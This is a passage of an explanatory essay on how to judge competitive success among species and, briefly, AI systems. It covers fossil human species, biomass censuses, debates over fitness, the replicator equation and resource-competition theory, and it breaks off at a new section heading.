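# How to judge who wins when species or intelligent agents compete

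## What a measure of success has to specify

Which competitor wins often depends on how success is measured. Biologists may call a species successful because it has many members, has driven out its rivals, takes a large share of the energy in its surroundings, or has lasted a long time. People judge game strategies and AI systems in similar ways, and philosophers also ask how well the members of a successful group live.

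Whether *Homo erectus* or *Homo sapiens* has been more successful depends on whether success is measured by survival time or by population. *Homo erectus* appeared in Africa about two million years ago, spread through Asia as far as Java, and is now extinct. *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java, 117,000–108,000 years ago* (Rizal, Westaway and Zaim, 2019) dated its last known remains. *Homo sapiens*, our species, has existed for only about 300,000 years but has billions of members. Palomar College's *Homo erectus* describes the older species as "very successful" even though its numbers apparently stayed low. In *Archaic human species Homo erectus mastered the rainforest in China* (2026), the geochronologist Kira Westaway points out that *Homo erectus* survived six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far, yet people think of it as "unsuccessful" at adapting.

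The dates are uncertain, but not enough to change the order. The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* gives *Homo erectus* more than 1.5 million years of fossils and *Homo sapiens* perhaps 400,000 years, a ratio of roughly four to one. Christopher Bae, an anthropologist who helped redate three Chinese skulls to about 1.77 million years, suggests in Live Science's *'Absolute surprise': Homo erectus skulls found in China* that *Homo erectus* originated about 2.6 million years ago, which would bring the ratio to about eight to one.

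Better fossils will not settle which species did better, because anyone comparing species has to specify five things: who competes, what to count, over what period, whether to count in absolute terms or relative to rivals, and by whose standard the result is good.

### Who competes, and what to count

*Homo erectus* died out as a species, but its lineage may have survived. A lineage is a population and its descendants, or an AI model and the versions that developers build from it. Most researchers, according to the Natural History Museum, accept *Homo erectus* as an ancestor of modern humans. If they are right, its lineage survives, and so does its clade, which is the species together with all its descendant species. Choosing to measure a lineage instead of a species also changes the starting date. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* describes fossils about 773,000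 years old as evidence of an African lineage ancestral to *Homo sapiens*. Dating humanity from that lineage, rather than from the origin of the species, more than doubles its age.

Judging success by which genes survive gives yet another answer. AP's *New Clues About Homo Erectus Emerge from Study of Ancient Teeth* reports that researchers extracted enamel proteins from the 400,000-year-old teeth of six *Homo erectus* individuals in China. They found a variant that also occurs in Denisovans, an extinct human group, and in a small fraction of living people. The researchers think it may have passed to Denisovans through interbreeding and later from them to *Homo sapiens*. An outside anthropologist cautions that *Homo erectus* could instead have been the Denisovans' direct ancestor, but in either case the variant has outlived the species.

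A measure of success for AI systems also has to specify what is competing, such as an instance (one running copy of a model), the model itself, or its lineage. A developer can shut down every instance of a model and still build new versions from it, so the lineage can outlast the model. Strategies can also compete, regardless of who follows them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can spread.

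The simplest thing to count is members. The main alternatives are these:

- Fitness: the expected rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants in a given environment.
- Displacement: the process by which one competitor drives another out of a shared environment.
- Dominance: a clade's abundance together with the share of biomass and energy it appropriates, in the sense of the biologist E. O. Wilson.
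- Control: the ability to decide how to use a resource and to keep others from it.
- Persistence: how long a lineage lasts, or how long one can expect it to last.
- Welfare: how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

A competitor that leads on one of these measures may not lead on the others. *Homo sapiens* now lives on Java and *Homo erectus* does not, but on present evidence *Homo sapiens* did not displace *Homo erectus* there, because the two never met on the island. The earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* on Java is only about 73,000 years old, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fossils From Some of the Last Homo Erectus Hint at the End*, and by then *Homo erectus* had apparently been gone for at least 35,000 years.

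### Over what period, and against whom

The result of a count depends on when somebody takes it. At Drimolen Cave in South Africa, fossils from two million years ago include both *Homo erectus* and *Paranthropus robustus*, a relative with huge teeth and a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. According to SciTechDaily's *Homo erectus Was Outnumbered 10 to One by Another Human Relative*, *Paranthropus* outnumbered *Homo erectus* there by more than ten to one. The lead researcher, Jesse Martin, calls the *Homo* line "ultimately the successful one" but says it looked less likely to succeed at the time. One cave can't show how common each species was elsewhere, and its bones may over-represent whichever species died there more often. Still, an observer at Drimolen who judged by numbers would probably have picked *Paranthropus*, which later died out.

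Survival times are also harder to compare when one competitor is still alive. Comparing how long *Homo erectus* lasted with how long *Homo sapiens* has lasted so far leaves out whatever time *Homo sapiens* has left. Estimating that time requires a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a lineage ends, given that it has lasted so far.

A measure of success must also specify whether it uses absolute numbers or relative frequency, which is a type's share of the population. If a type grows from 100 members to 200 while the whole population grows from 1,000 to 4,000, its numbers have doubled but its share has fallen from 10% to 5%. In biology, relative frequency is often what matters. Andrew Buskell argues in *Human Success*, a review of a book with the same title, that biological success always involves a contrast class, the set of rivals a competitor is judged against.

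How successful a species looks can depend mostly on which species it is compared with. People usually compare *Homo sapiens* with other primates, and its spread looks astonishing next to that of gorillas. The anthropologist Susan Antón thinks this is the wrong comparison, because human ancestors left the typical primate niche nearly two million years ago. *Homo sapiens* looks less unusual next to *Homo erectus*, which also spread across a vast territory and survived more than a million and a half years longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far. Tardigrades, microscopic animals also known as water bears, have an enormous population and range too, but they are about four orders of magnitude smaller than people and do not compete with them directly.

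### By whose standard

None of this explains why a high count should be good. In the introduction to the essay collection *Human Success*, Desmond and Ramsey (2023) distinguish a descriptive sense of "success" from an ethical one. In the descriptive sense, success is a species-level metric such as population size, geographic range, or ecological dominance measured by how much biomass a species consumes. An ant species that spreads around the globe is successful in this sense. The ethical sense concerns what makes a life good. For Aristotle's followers, a human life has a purpose and succeeds when the person realises it, regardless of how many people there are. Desmond and Ramsey also note that "success" can mean power in everyday use, and that someone who wants this kind of success may sacrifice friends, family and well-being for wealth or rank.

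Their contributors use the word in both senses. Matt Grove looks at population size, geographical spread and biomass. Agustín Fuentes looks at equity and argues that the species cannot be successful unless its individuals have opportunities to flourish. Marion Hourdequin argues for keeping several concepts of success to match people's different goals.

Daniel McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, another chapter of the volume, argues that a biologist cannot stay with the descriptive sense and leave values out, because "success" always assumes a standard. He argues against the view that evolution supplies its own standard, just as the rules of tennis settle who has won a match. On that view, natural selection is a competition, competitions have winners, and so success is winning.

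He has three replies. First, a biologist who only wants to report that something has increased can say "trend", and McShea suspects that people who say "success" instead want to put the trend in a good light. Second, he asks readers to imagine a species that expands by squandering resources and destroying its competitors, and leaves its environment depleted. Evolution has favoured it, yet many people would be uneasy about calling it successful because of values that have nothing to do with selection. Third, he argues that success is more than winning even in tennis, where people also admire Roger Federer for his sportsmanship and Venus Williams for those she inspired to follow her. Evolution, too, favours more than fitness. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon hold that accidents accumulate in the absence of selection, so organisms and their parts tend to become more varied and more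 complex. A species might then grow more complex and, as a result, more likely to die out, and nothing in evolution determines whether its complexity or its survival counts for more.

This last reply seems the strongest. A biologist who defines "success" as population growth alone still needs a reason for choosing it from the many things that evolution favours, even though the definition deals with the loaded word and the destructive species.

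### The six value bases

In 1990, the political philosopher Robert McShea listed six possible sources for such a reason, which he called value bases. A value basis is the source of the standard by which people call something a success. Three of the six lie outside human beings (God, reason and nature) and three are human (the unique individual, culture and human nature). Daniel McShea accepts the list as complete and searches it for a basis suited to studying evolutionary success.

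He drops God because most people have no direct way of knowing what God prefers. He drops reason because David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, argued that no conclusion about better and worse follows logically from facts alone. Nature, taken literally, has no preferences, and even if somebody found that it valued complexity, people could still value simplicity. If the unique individual sets the standard, success is whatever each person says it is. Two people who disagree are both right, and a person who switches from favoring population growth to favoring population control within five minutes is right both times. Culture is a more stable standard, but researchers who equate success with technological sophistication cannot show that a culture that sees sophistication as failure is wrong.

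McShea still allows a weaker appeal to nature. Evolution has no values, but it does promote some outcomes, and a researcher can ask which ones. He calls this the nature "value" basis, with quotation marks because the word is a metaphor. Researchers have proposed many candidates, including intelligence, diversity and control of the environment. McShea finds that they have quantitatively documented a trend across all life and its whole history for only three: body size, energy rate density (the flow of energy per unit of mass) and hierarchy (the number of levels of parts within wholes).

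McShea also keeps human nature as a basis for judging success. By this standard, a successful species is one whose properties people generally approve of. He grants that cultures differ enormously in what they say and do, but holds that the underlying sentiments differ much less. A foreigner watching a crowd salute its flag may see only a piece of cloth on a stick, but he would feel much the same as the crowd does about symbols of a heritage he shared. The standard depends on the sentiments of one species, and if spiders could form opinions, they would disagree with people about how to treat mates. McShea thinks this is a small weakness because humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only species that can take part in the discussion.

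Buskell finds this basis the harder one to accept. Researchers can learn what people approve of only by testing or asking them, and everyone they ask already has a culture, so they can't isolate the sentiments that all people share. He also raises the moral worry that a genocidal culture might exterminate all the others and then approve of what it had done. McShea can partly answer this worry, because he means the deeply rooted sentiments that people share, not the approval of whoever survives. But this answer requires a way to tell deep sentiments from cultural ones, and he admits that it is very difficult to say exactly what the shared sentiments are.

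### Sliding from one basis to the other

McShea calls the bases incommensurate because they measure success in different senses, and no common standard can settle a conflict between them. For example, a species that wipes out its competitors and threatens the planet's diversity is successful judged by what evolution promotes, but may well be a failure judged by what people approve of. These verdicts do not contradict each other, and there is no further fact about whether the species is really successful. Appealing to God's preferences would only add another standard.

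He warns against changing standards partway through an argument. Suppose a writer measures success by population growth and shows that humans have done well for most of their history. The writer then says that recent efforts at population control, if they work, will be further evidence of human success. Growth was a success on the nature "value" basis, but limiting it is a success only by the standard of human nature, because people like plentiful resources and happiness. A writer who uses both standards can count either a rising or a falling population as success, and can no longer identify a failure.

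The same shift between standards is harder to spot when the two agree, as when someone supports a claim about rising population and resource use by adding that people have become happier. McShea holds that success by one standard is not evidence of success by the other, or even relevant to it. This is logically correct. The two kinds of success might still rise together, and McShea allows that evolution may sometimes favour happiness, but a researcher could discover this only by measuring each separately. He does not object to applying both standards to one species, as long as it is clear which standard each verdict uses.

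McShea concedes that there is no objective way to choose a value basis, because a basis is a way of framing questions about value and not the kind of thing for which there could be evidence. The choice therefore seems arbitrary, as does every verdict that depends on it. He answers that people choose a basis for a purpose, and that some bases suit a given purpose better than others. He keeps two of the six because his own purpose is to study aspects of success that are knowable and stable, over time and from person to person.

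This still leaves a difficulty, since people can have different purposes. Someone who wants to know how a human species survived nearly two million years of changing climates has good reason to measure persistence, and will rank *Homo erectus* first. Someone deciding what kind of future to work for has more reason to start from what people care about, because nobody is obliged to choose the outcomes that evolution promotes. These two people could rank *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* in opposite orders without disagreeing. People can still argue about whether a basis serves its user's stated purpose, as Buskell does in objecting that nobody can observe the shared sentiments.

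## Population size and biomass

Someone who ranks species by abundance still has to choose what to count. Biologists mainly use four counts, and each answers a different question:

- Headcount is the number of individuals alive at one time. It shows how many separate organisms a group has.
- Biomass is the total mass of those individuals. Researchers often measure only the carbon, so that watery and dry organisms are comparable. It shows how much living material a group has built up.
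- Geographic range is the area in which a species lives. It gives some idea of how many kinds of environment the species tolerates, and how much of it a local disaster could reach.
- Number of species applies to clades and other large groups. It reflects how often a lineage has split into new species that survived.

A group can rank high on one measure and low on another. Insects have about a million described species, far more than most groups, but make up a tiny fraction of the world's biomass. Antarctic krill, a single species, has about 25 times the biomass of all wild birds combined.

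### The biomass census

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the mass of every major group of organisms. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon.

| Group | Biomass (gigatons of carbon) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 |
| Archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) | 7 | 13 |
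| Protists (mostly single-celled, such as amoebas) | 4 | 4 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 |

The team extrapolated each kingdom's biomass from local samples because a whole kingdom can't be weighed directly. For marine bacteria, for instance, they multiplied the average number of cells per volume of seawater at each depth by the volume of water at that depth, then by the carbon in a typical cell. For other groups, they looked for a relation between local biomass and a variable already mapped worldwide, such as temperature or rainfall, and used it to estimate biomass in unsampled places. When independent methods gave different answers, they usually took the geometric mean.

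Dividing and multiplying each estimate by its uncertainty factor gives roughly a 95% confidence interval. The estimate for bacteria is 70 gigatons with a factor of 10, so they could weigh from 7 to 700 gigatons, and the upper end exceeds the estimate for plants. Bar-On and colleagues therefore estimate a probability of about 90% that plants are the heaviest kingdom. The comparison also depends on what counts as living material. About 70% of plant biomass is stems and trunks, which are mostly wood and have little metabolic activity. About 90% of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, where cells may take thousands of years to replace themselves. If both are excluded, plants still lead with about 150 gigatons, but fungi (12) outweigh bacteria (9).

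Marine arthropods such as crustaceans weigh about 1 gigaton in total, fish 0.7, livestock 0.1, humans 0.06, wild mammals 0.007 and wild birds 0.002. Humans make up about 3% of animal biomass and about 0.01% of all biomass.

Later work has changed some of these numbers but not their order. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million and wild marine mammals at 40 million, this time in live weight, which includes water. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where the paper's team works, gives about 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals. Carbon is about a sixth of a mammal's live weight, according to a forum summary of the paper, so the new total for wild mammals is about 0.01 gigatons of carbon, compared with 0.007 in the first census. Most of the increase is in marine mammals, for which the uncertainty range is 20 to 80 million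 tonnes.

By contrast, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) lowered the biomass estimate for land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, from 0.2 to 0.15 gigatons of carbon. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* used measurements from about 500 sites and also narrowed the estimate's uncertainty, which had been about fifteenfold. The estimate for arthropods living above ground remains weak because the team found only two studies that had measured whole communities of tree-dwelling arthropods in tropical forests.

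### Heads against mass

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) estimates from 489 field studies that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every living person. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson had earlier estimated up to 10 quadrillion. The paper puts the ants' total mass at 12 million tonnes of carbon, only a fifth of humanity's, though popular accounts often claim that the two are equal.

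More than three-quarters of those ants come from a correction for ants that the sampling methods would have missed. The team multiplied the average number of ants per square metre of leaf litter in each biome (a major habitat type, such as tropical savanna) by the biome's area, then added a rough estimate for ants in trees. This gives about 4.4 quadrillion. But these samples catch mainly foragers, which make up about 22% of a typical colony, so the team multiplied the result by 100/22. If foragers made up 44% of a colony, the total would be half as large. The published margin of 5 quadrillion either way reflects variation among the samples and does not cover an error in the 22%.

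The count may also be too low, because it leaves out underground species and the ants of boreal forests, and assumes that every forager is out of the nest at once. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, a commentary on the work, Fayle and Klimes (2022) consider it a great improvement on earlier estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues used different data and estimated 50 quadrillion ants outside trees, with a range of 10 to 90 quadrillion, but nearly the same mass. None of this uncertainty changes the fact that ants outnumber humans by a factor of millions but have less total mass.

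| Group | Individuals | Biomass (million tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Soil mites and springtails | about 10,000 quadrillion | about 20 |
| Ants | about 20 quadrillion | about 12 |
| Humans | about 8 billion | about 60 |

Humans rank last by number but first by total mass, and a similar reversal occurs among soil arthropods. Mites and springtails, tiny relatives of spiders and insects, make up more than 95% of soil arthropods by number but only about a fifth by mass, while termites alone make up about 40% of the mass. Rodents and bats account for over 90% of individual wild mammals, according to Our World in Data, but large plant-eaters such as white-tailed deer, wild boar and African elephants make up most of the wild mammal mass on land.

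The table also compares a single species, humans, with a whole family, ants, which has more than 15,700 named species and subspecies. Krill would be a fairer comparison for humans, and their biomass of about 50 million tonnes of carbon is nearly as large as ours.

### Body size and the food chain

Headcounts favour small organisms because the same amount of living material makes many more small bodies than large ones. In *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues (2021) sorted marine life into size classes, each covering a tenfold range of body mass. Most classes held close to a billion tonnes of live weight, which amounts to 10<sup>15</sup> one-gram animals or 10<sup>12</sup> one-kilogram animals. Numbers therefore fall about tenfold for every tenfold increase in body mass, so a raw headcount across very different sizes mostly measures size.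 A thousand individuals may be a large population for a whale species but would be a remnant for krill, so headcounts are more informative when the species compared are similar in size.

Biomass avoids this problem but has another, because a species' place in the food chain limits how much of it there can be. Animals burn most of the energy they eat, and many organisms at each level die uneaten. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* reports a classic estimate that only about 10% of the available energy passes from one level to the next. If plants capture 10,000 units of energy, plant-eaters get about 1,000, their predators 100, and the predators of those predators 10. A top predator species could be the best hunter in its environment and still have little total biomass. Extra prey does not fully make up for this. Predator biomass tends to rise with only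 the three-quarters power of prey biomass, so sixteen times as much prey supports about eight times as much predator biomass.

The limit applies to the flow of energy, so consumers can still outweigh producers at any given moment. Bar-On and colleagues found that about 1 gigaton of producers in the oceans, mostly microscopic, supports about 5 gigatons of consumers. The standing mass of a group is roughly its yearly production multiplied by how many years the material lasts. Marine producers replace themselves within days, while some of the fish that depend on them take years. The producers make more living material than the consumers do, but it disappears almost as fast as they make it. For the same reason, land holds roughly eighty times as much biomass as the sea, much of it in long-lasting wood, even though the plants and algae in each produce about equal amounts each year.

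### The equal fitness paradigm

Abundance depends heavily on size and diet, so one response is to look for a measure that corrects for both. In 2018 the ecologists James Brown and Charles Hall and the mathematical biologist Richard Sibly proposed such a measure and concluded that nearly all species are about equally fit. Under their "equal fitness paradigm", each species passes about the same amount of energy per gram of parent to surviving offspring over a lifetime. Dunn illustrates this in *What Species Is Most Fit for Life?* by comparing an alga with an elephant. The alga produces its own body mass in a day but lives only a day, while the elephant produces new tissue far more slowly but for decades.

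*An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* gives the equation:

E = P × G × F × Q

Energetic fitness is E = PGFQ, where P is the rate at which a gram of organism produces new biomass, G is generation time, F is the fraction of that production that ends up in surviving offspring, and Q is the energy in a gram of biomass, about 22.4 kilojoules. Suppose a small animal produces 10 grams per gram of body mass each year, has a generation time of one year, and puts 10% of its production into surviving offspring. Suppose a large animal produces 0.5 grams per gram each year, has a generation time of 10 years, and puts 20% into surviving offspring. Both leave one gram of surviving offspring per gram of parent, so E is 22.4 kilojoules per gram for each.

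If this is right, neither the ant's numbers nor the human's mass makes it the fitter species. Species with fast and slow ways of life are equally fit, and any advantage one species gains is temporary, because its competitors evolve in response.

In *Are All Species Created Equal?*, Glazier (2026) rejects the paradigm, partly because it ignores the timing of reproduction. A deer and a deer mouse may leave similar numbers of surviving young over a lifetime, but mice mature earlier and so go through more generations in the same period. Suppose that every female of either species leaves two surviving daughters, and that a generation takes six months for mice and four years for deer. After four years, the deer population has doubled, while the mouse population has doubled eight times, to 256 times its original size.

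This objection matters only when populations are changing. If each female leaves exactly one surviving daughter, neither population grows, however short its generations are. The paradigm's supporters assume stable populations, and Glazier replies that most populations fluctuate, especially those of small organisms, which can multiply quickly when food is plentiful. He also points out that in a stable population parents must, on average, exactly replace themselves. Equal fitness follows from assuming stability and would hold for any stable species, including one about to lose its only habitat. This seems the more damaging point, because a measure that gives every stable species the same score cannot show which is doing better.

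The data do not support an exact tie either. Glazier reanalysed birds and mammals using figures that the paradigm's supporters had collected, and found that lifetime production of surviving offspring per gram of parent falls as body size rises. The slopes imply that a tenfold heavier bird produces about 26% less, and a tenfold heavier mammal about 19% less. Dividing by the age at which females mature, to account for timing, makes the drop about 50% in both groups. Species of the same size also differ by a factor of 100 or more, though some of that spread may be measurement error, since Glazier considers many of the generation times in the original data unrealistic. He did not correct for related species resembling each other, but he doubts that doing so would remove the trend.

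A trade-off between reproduction and survival does not by itself make species equal. *Different but equal*, a critique of a related theory in ecology, uses a simple model to show that species tie only if higher mortality exactly offsets higher fecundity. A species that falls short of this balance soon goes extinct in the model.

Glazier's last main objection is that the paradigm leaves out population size and range. Two species can have the same lifetime production even if one lives across a continent and the other in a single valley, but the widespread one will usually be less likely to die out. He thinks fitness varies greatly among species, so they can be ranked, but the order depends on the measure. Small, fast-breeding organisms rank highest by potential growth rate, and abundant, widespread species rank highest by their prospects of survival. Large organisms may rank highest by how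 efficiently they acquire resources, though Glazier says this pattern needs more testing.

### What a count leaves out

A single count cannot show whether a population is growing, and even repeated counts can mislead. Some local populations have more deaths than births and last only because immigrants keep arriving. Their numbers may hold steady for years, but these populations would collapse if immigration stopped. A large population can still be at risk if all its members live in one place or depend on one source of food.

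A rising total can also hide a decline in part of a group. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the biomass of wild mammals is about a sixth of what it was before humans helped wipe out many large species, while the biomass of all mammals is about four times what it was. The early figures are uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that researchers have underestimated how many wild plant-eaters once lived. If so, wild mammals have declined more than these estimates suggest, and total mammal biomass has risen less.

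Livestock account for most of that increase and now outweigh wild mammals by about ten to one. People decide how many of these animals to breed and when to kill them, so the animals' biomass does not give them control. It also does not measure how well they live.

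## Fitness and the displacement of rivals

A single count cannot show whether a type is likely to increase in number, so biologists also estimate its fitness. The simplest version is absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring an individual has in its lifetime. If an asexual plant has an absolute fitness of 1.1, its descendants increase by about 10% per generation.

A type can grow like this and still lose share to faster-growing rivals, and if this continues it will become a tiny minority. Natural selection makes some types more common at the expense of others, so a type's success depends on how fast it grows compared with its rivals.

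### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the shares change:

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f̄)

- x<sub>i</sub> is the relative frequency of type i, from 0 to 1.
- dx<sub>i</sub>/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time.
- f<sub>i</sub> is the fitness of type i, here its growth rate per member.
- f̄ is the average growth rate of the population, with each type weighted by its share.

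The bracket gives the direction of change. A type gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly, even if its own numbers are rising. The x<sub>i</sub> in front means that a rare type gains share slowly at first, because it has few members to multiply. Its gains slow again once it is very common, because the average growth rate is then close to its own.

Suppose type A makes up 20% of a population and grows by 5% a year, while type B makes up 80% and grows by 2%. The average growth rate is 2.6%, so A's share rises at 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.026) = 0.0048, or about half a percentage point a year. Now suppose that A shrinks by 1% a year and B by 4%. The average is −3.4%, so A's growth rate is still 2.4 percentage points above the average, and its share rises as fast as before. Changing every growth rate by the same amount doesn't affect the equation's result, so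 A's share can rise equally fast whether the population is growing or shrinking.

In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues describe a key limitation of models based on relative fitness. The modeller sets the population size separately, and it stays the same however low average fitness falls. Researchers also cannot use relative fitness to compare members of different populations.

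### Several definitions of fitness

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) lists five definitions of fitness that depend only on an individual's own traits and its surroundings, and biologists also use others. The definitions differ because biologists use each to answer a different question.

A type whose members give birth at a rate of 0.2 per day and die at a rate of 0.1 per day has an absolute fitness of 0.2/0.1 = 2, because each member lives ten days and leaves two offspring on average. It grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day. A second type with birth and death rates of 2 and 1 per day also leaves two offspring per lifetime, but its growth rate is ten times as high. Smith and colleagues note that after a disaster kills much of a population, selection favours the faster type because it refills the empty space sooner.

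Neither number measures a new type's chance of surviving its first few generations. A mutation starts with one carrier, which may die by accident before reproducing. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that if carriers leave an average of 1 + s offspring in an otherwise stable population, the mutation escapes extinction with a probability of about 2s when s is small. The more general formula is 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With an advantage of 5% and a variance of 1, the mutation has a 10% chance of establishing itself. If the variance is 2, the chance falls to 5%, even though carriers still have the same average number of offspring.

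When environments change from year to year, the geometric mean of a type's yearly multipliers is a better guide to its success than their ordinary average, because growth multiplies. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. Type A triples in a good year and falls to a fifth of its size in a bad one, while type B grows by half in a good year and loses a tenth in a bad one. A's average yearly multiplier is 1.6 and B's is 1.2. But after five good and five bad years, 1,000 members of A have become about 78, and 1,000 of B about 4,480. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two multipliers, is about 0.77 for A and 1.16 for B. A's higher average comes from rare runs of good years in which it multiplies enormously.

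*Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) states that, in its model, the type with the higher long-run growth rate will almost surely outnumber the other exponentially, unless it dies out first. The risk of extinction can change which strategy looks best, as in bet-hedging, where an organism gives up some expected offspring in return for less variation.

Desert plants hedge against drought by leaving some seeds dormant. If every seed germinates, a single drought can destroy the lineage, but a dormant seed produces nothing and may die in the soil. Smith and colleagues simulated such a plant with a 5% chance of total failure each year and 95% yearly survival for dormant seeds. A new type's long-run growth rate was highest when about 80% of its seeds germinated each year. Its chance of invading was highest at a much lower germination rate, because germinating less keeps numbers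 steadier while the type is still rare. When the team repeatedly let new types compete, the germination rate evolved to be lower than the rate that would be evolutionarily stable if only long-run growth mattered. They used populations of only about 25 to 80 plants to exaggerate the effect of chance, so the size of this gap can't be used to estimate the gap in real deserts.

This is consistent with *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022), which derives that the chance of invasion is proportional to long-run growth divided by the variance that comes from individual luck. The faster-growing of two strategies is therefore more likely to invade if they differ only in growth, but it can be less likely to invade if they also differ in how much their numbers fluctuate.

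### Competitive exclusion

A competitor that keeps gaining share in a common environment eventually displaces its rival. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) summarizes this as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It means that if two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and occupy the same ecological niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will die out.

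Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. This leaves their shares unchanged, just as changing every growth rate by the same amount does in the replicator equation, so the small difference in interest keeps compounding until the depositor earning 2.01% has everything. If both start with the same amount and interest compounds yearly, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the savings. Two nearly equal species could therefore live side by side for much longer than any ecologist could observe them.

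The best-known experiments come from the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause in the 1930s. His book *The Struggle for Existence* describes growing single-celled *Paramecium* in small tubes, starting with 20 cells of one species or 20 of each of two. Every day he spun the tubes so that the cells sank, replaced the liquid above them with a fresh ration of bacteria, and counted the cells in a sample. The daily replacement kept the food supply constant for 25 days. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* both reached large populations when grown alone. When they were grown together, according to Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource*, *P. aurelia* continued to grow well and *P. caudatum* declined to extinction.

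In the experiments reported in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934), *P. caudatum* had the higher rate of increase, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Whether *P. caudatum* survived also depended on its rival. It survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, and Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence* attributes this to diet, since *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast and the other two fed mainly on floating bacteria.

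Even the same two species can compete with different results. In an early experiment, Gause estimated that each *Stylonychia*, another single-celled organism, took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a richer medium with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly suppressed *Stylonychia* and was barely affected in return. The ecologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied between identical trials. So winning one contest is weak evidence that a species is the better competitor.

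Hardin doubted that any experiment could disprove the competitive exclusion principle. If one species dies out, the ecologist takes the principle as confirmed, and if both survive, the ecologist assumes that their niches differ and looks for the difference. He defended the principle as one part of a larger theory, much as physicists cannot test Newton's first law by itself. This is a fair defence, but the principle does little to help judge competitors unless someone can predict which one will win.

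### The resource rule and a worked example

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for predicting which species will win when they compete for a limiting resource. After measuring each species' R*, the resource level at which its growth just balances its losses, ecologists can predict that the species with the lowest R* will win. Above its R*, a species multiplies and uses up more of the resource, and below it the species declines. A species growing alone therefore drives the resource down to its own R*. If a rival can still grow at that level, it multiplies, lowers the resource further, and starves the first species out.

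A chemostat shows this with exact numbers. It is a vessel into which fresh nutrient flows at a constant rate while the mixed contents, including some of the organisms, flow out equally fast. The dilution rate D is the fraction of the contents replaced per unit of time. Each population N changes according to

dN/dt = N(μR/(K + R) − D)

where R is the resource level in the vessel, μ is the maximum growth rate, and K is the resource level at which the species grows at half that maximum. Setting growth equal to D gives R* = KD/(μ − D). Once a species has settled alone, its population is N = y(S − R*), where S is the resource level in the inflow and y is the yield, the number of individuals produced per unit of resource.

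Let D be 0.2 and S be 20.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate μ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half-saturation level K | 10 | 2 |
| Yield y | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Break-even level R* | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Population when alone | 8.75 | 1.87 |

Species 1 can grow twice as fast as species 2 and turns each unit of resource into five times as many individuals. Suppose its population has settled at 8.75, with the resource at 2.5, when a few members of species 2 arrive. At that level species 2 grows at 0.5 × 2.5/4.5, or about 0.28, more than the 0.2 it loses to outflow. It multiplies and pushes the resource below 2.5, where species 1 can no longer replace its losses. The resource eventually settles at 1.33 and only species 2 is left, with a population of 1.87. Species 1 cannot come back, because at that resource level it grows at only about 0.12.

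The slower grower has won, and the vessel now holds about 79% fewer individuals. Yield does not affect which species wins because it does not appear in the formula for R*. A species that uses the resource efficiently cannot save the leftover resource for its own offspring, since its rival takes it. Displacement does not always lower the population, though. If the two species exchanged yields, species 2 would still win, and its population would be about 9.33. An observer therefore cannot predict the size of the winner's population just from knowing which species displaced the other.

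The result also depends on the dilution rate. Species 1 grows faster when the resource is above 6, and species 2 grows faster below that. At a dilution rate above 0.375, outflow keeps the resource above 6, so species 1 wins. At 0.4, for instance, the break-even levels are 6.67 for species 1 and 8 for species 2.

Researchers can measure R* for each species alone, so a competition experiment can prove the rule wrong. This largely avoids Hardin's problem. Hsu (1993), in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems*, describes three experiments by Hansen and Hubbell with bacteria in a chemostat. In two of them, the predicted winner won despite starting with a much smaller population. In the third, they added an antibiotic to make the break-even levels nearly equal, and both strains survived for all 120 hours of the experiment. The theory predicts this result, but 120 hours is too short to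 show that the strains could coexist permanently.

*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported Tilman's theory. It also cites a review of 25 studies of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae), all but two of which strongly supported the theory. Researchers know much less about how well the theory works in natural communities, where conditions vary.

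### When neither competitor wins

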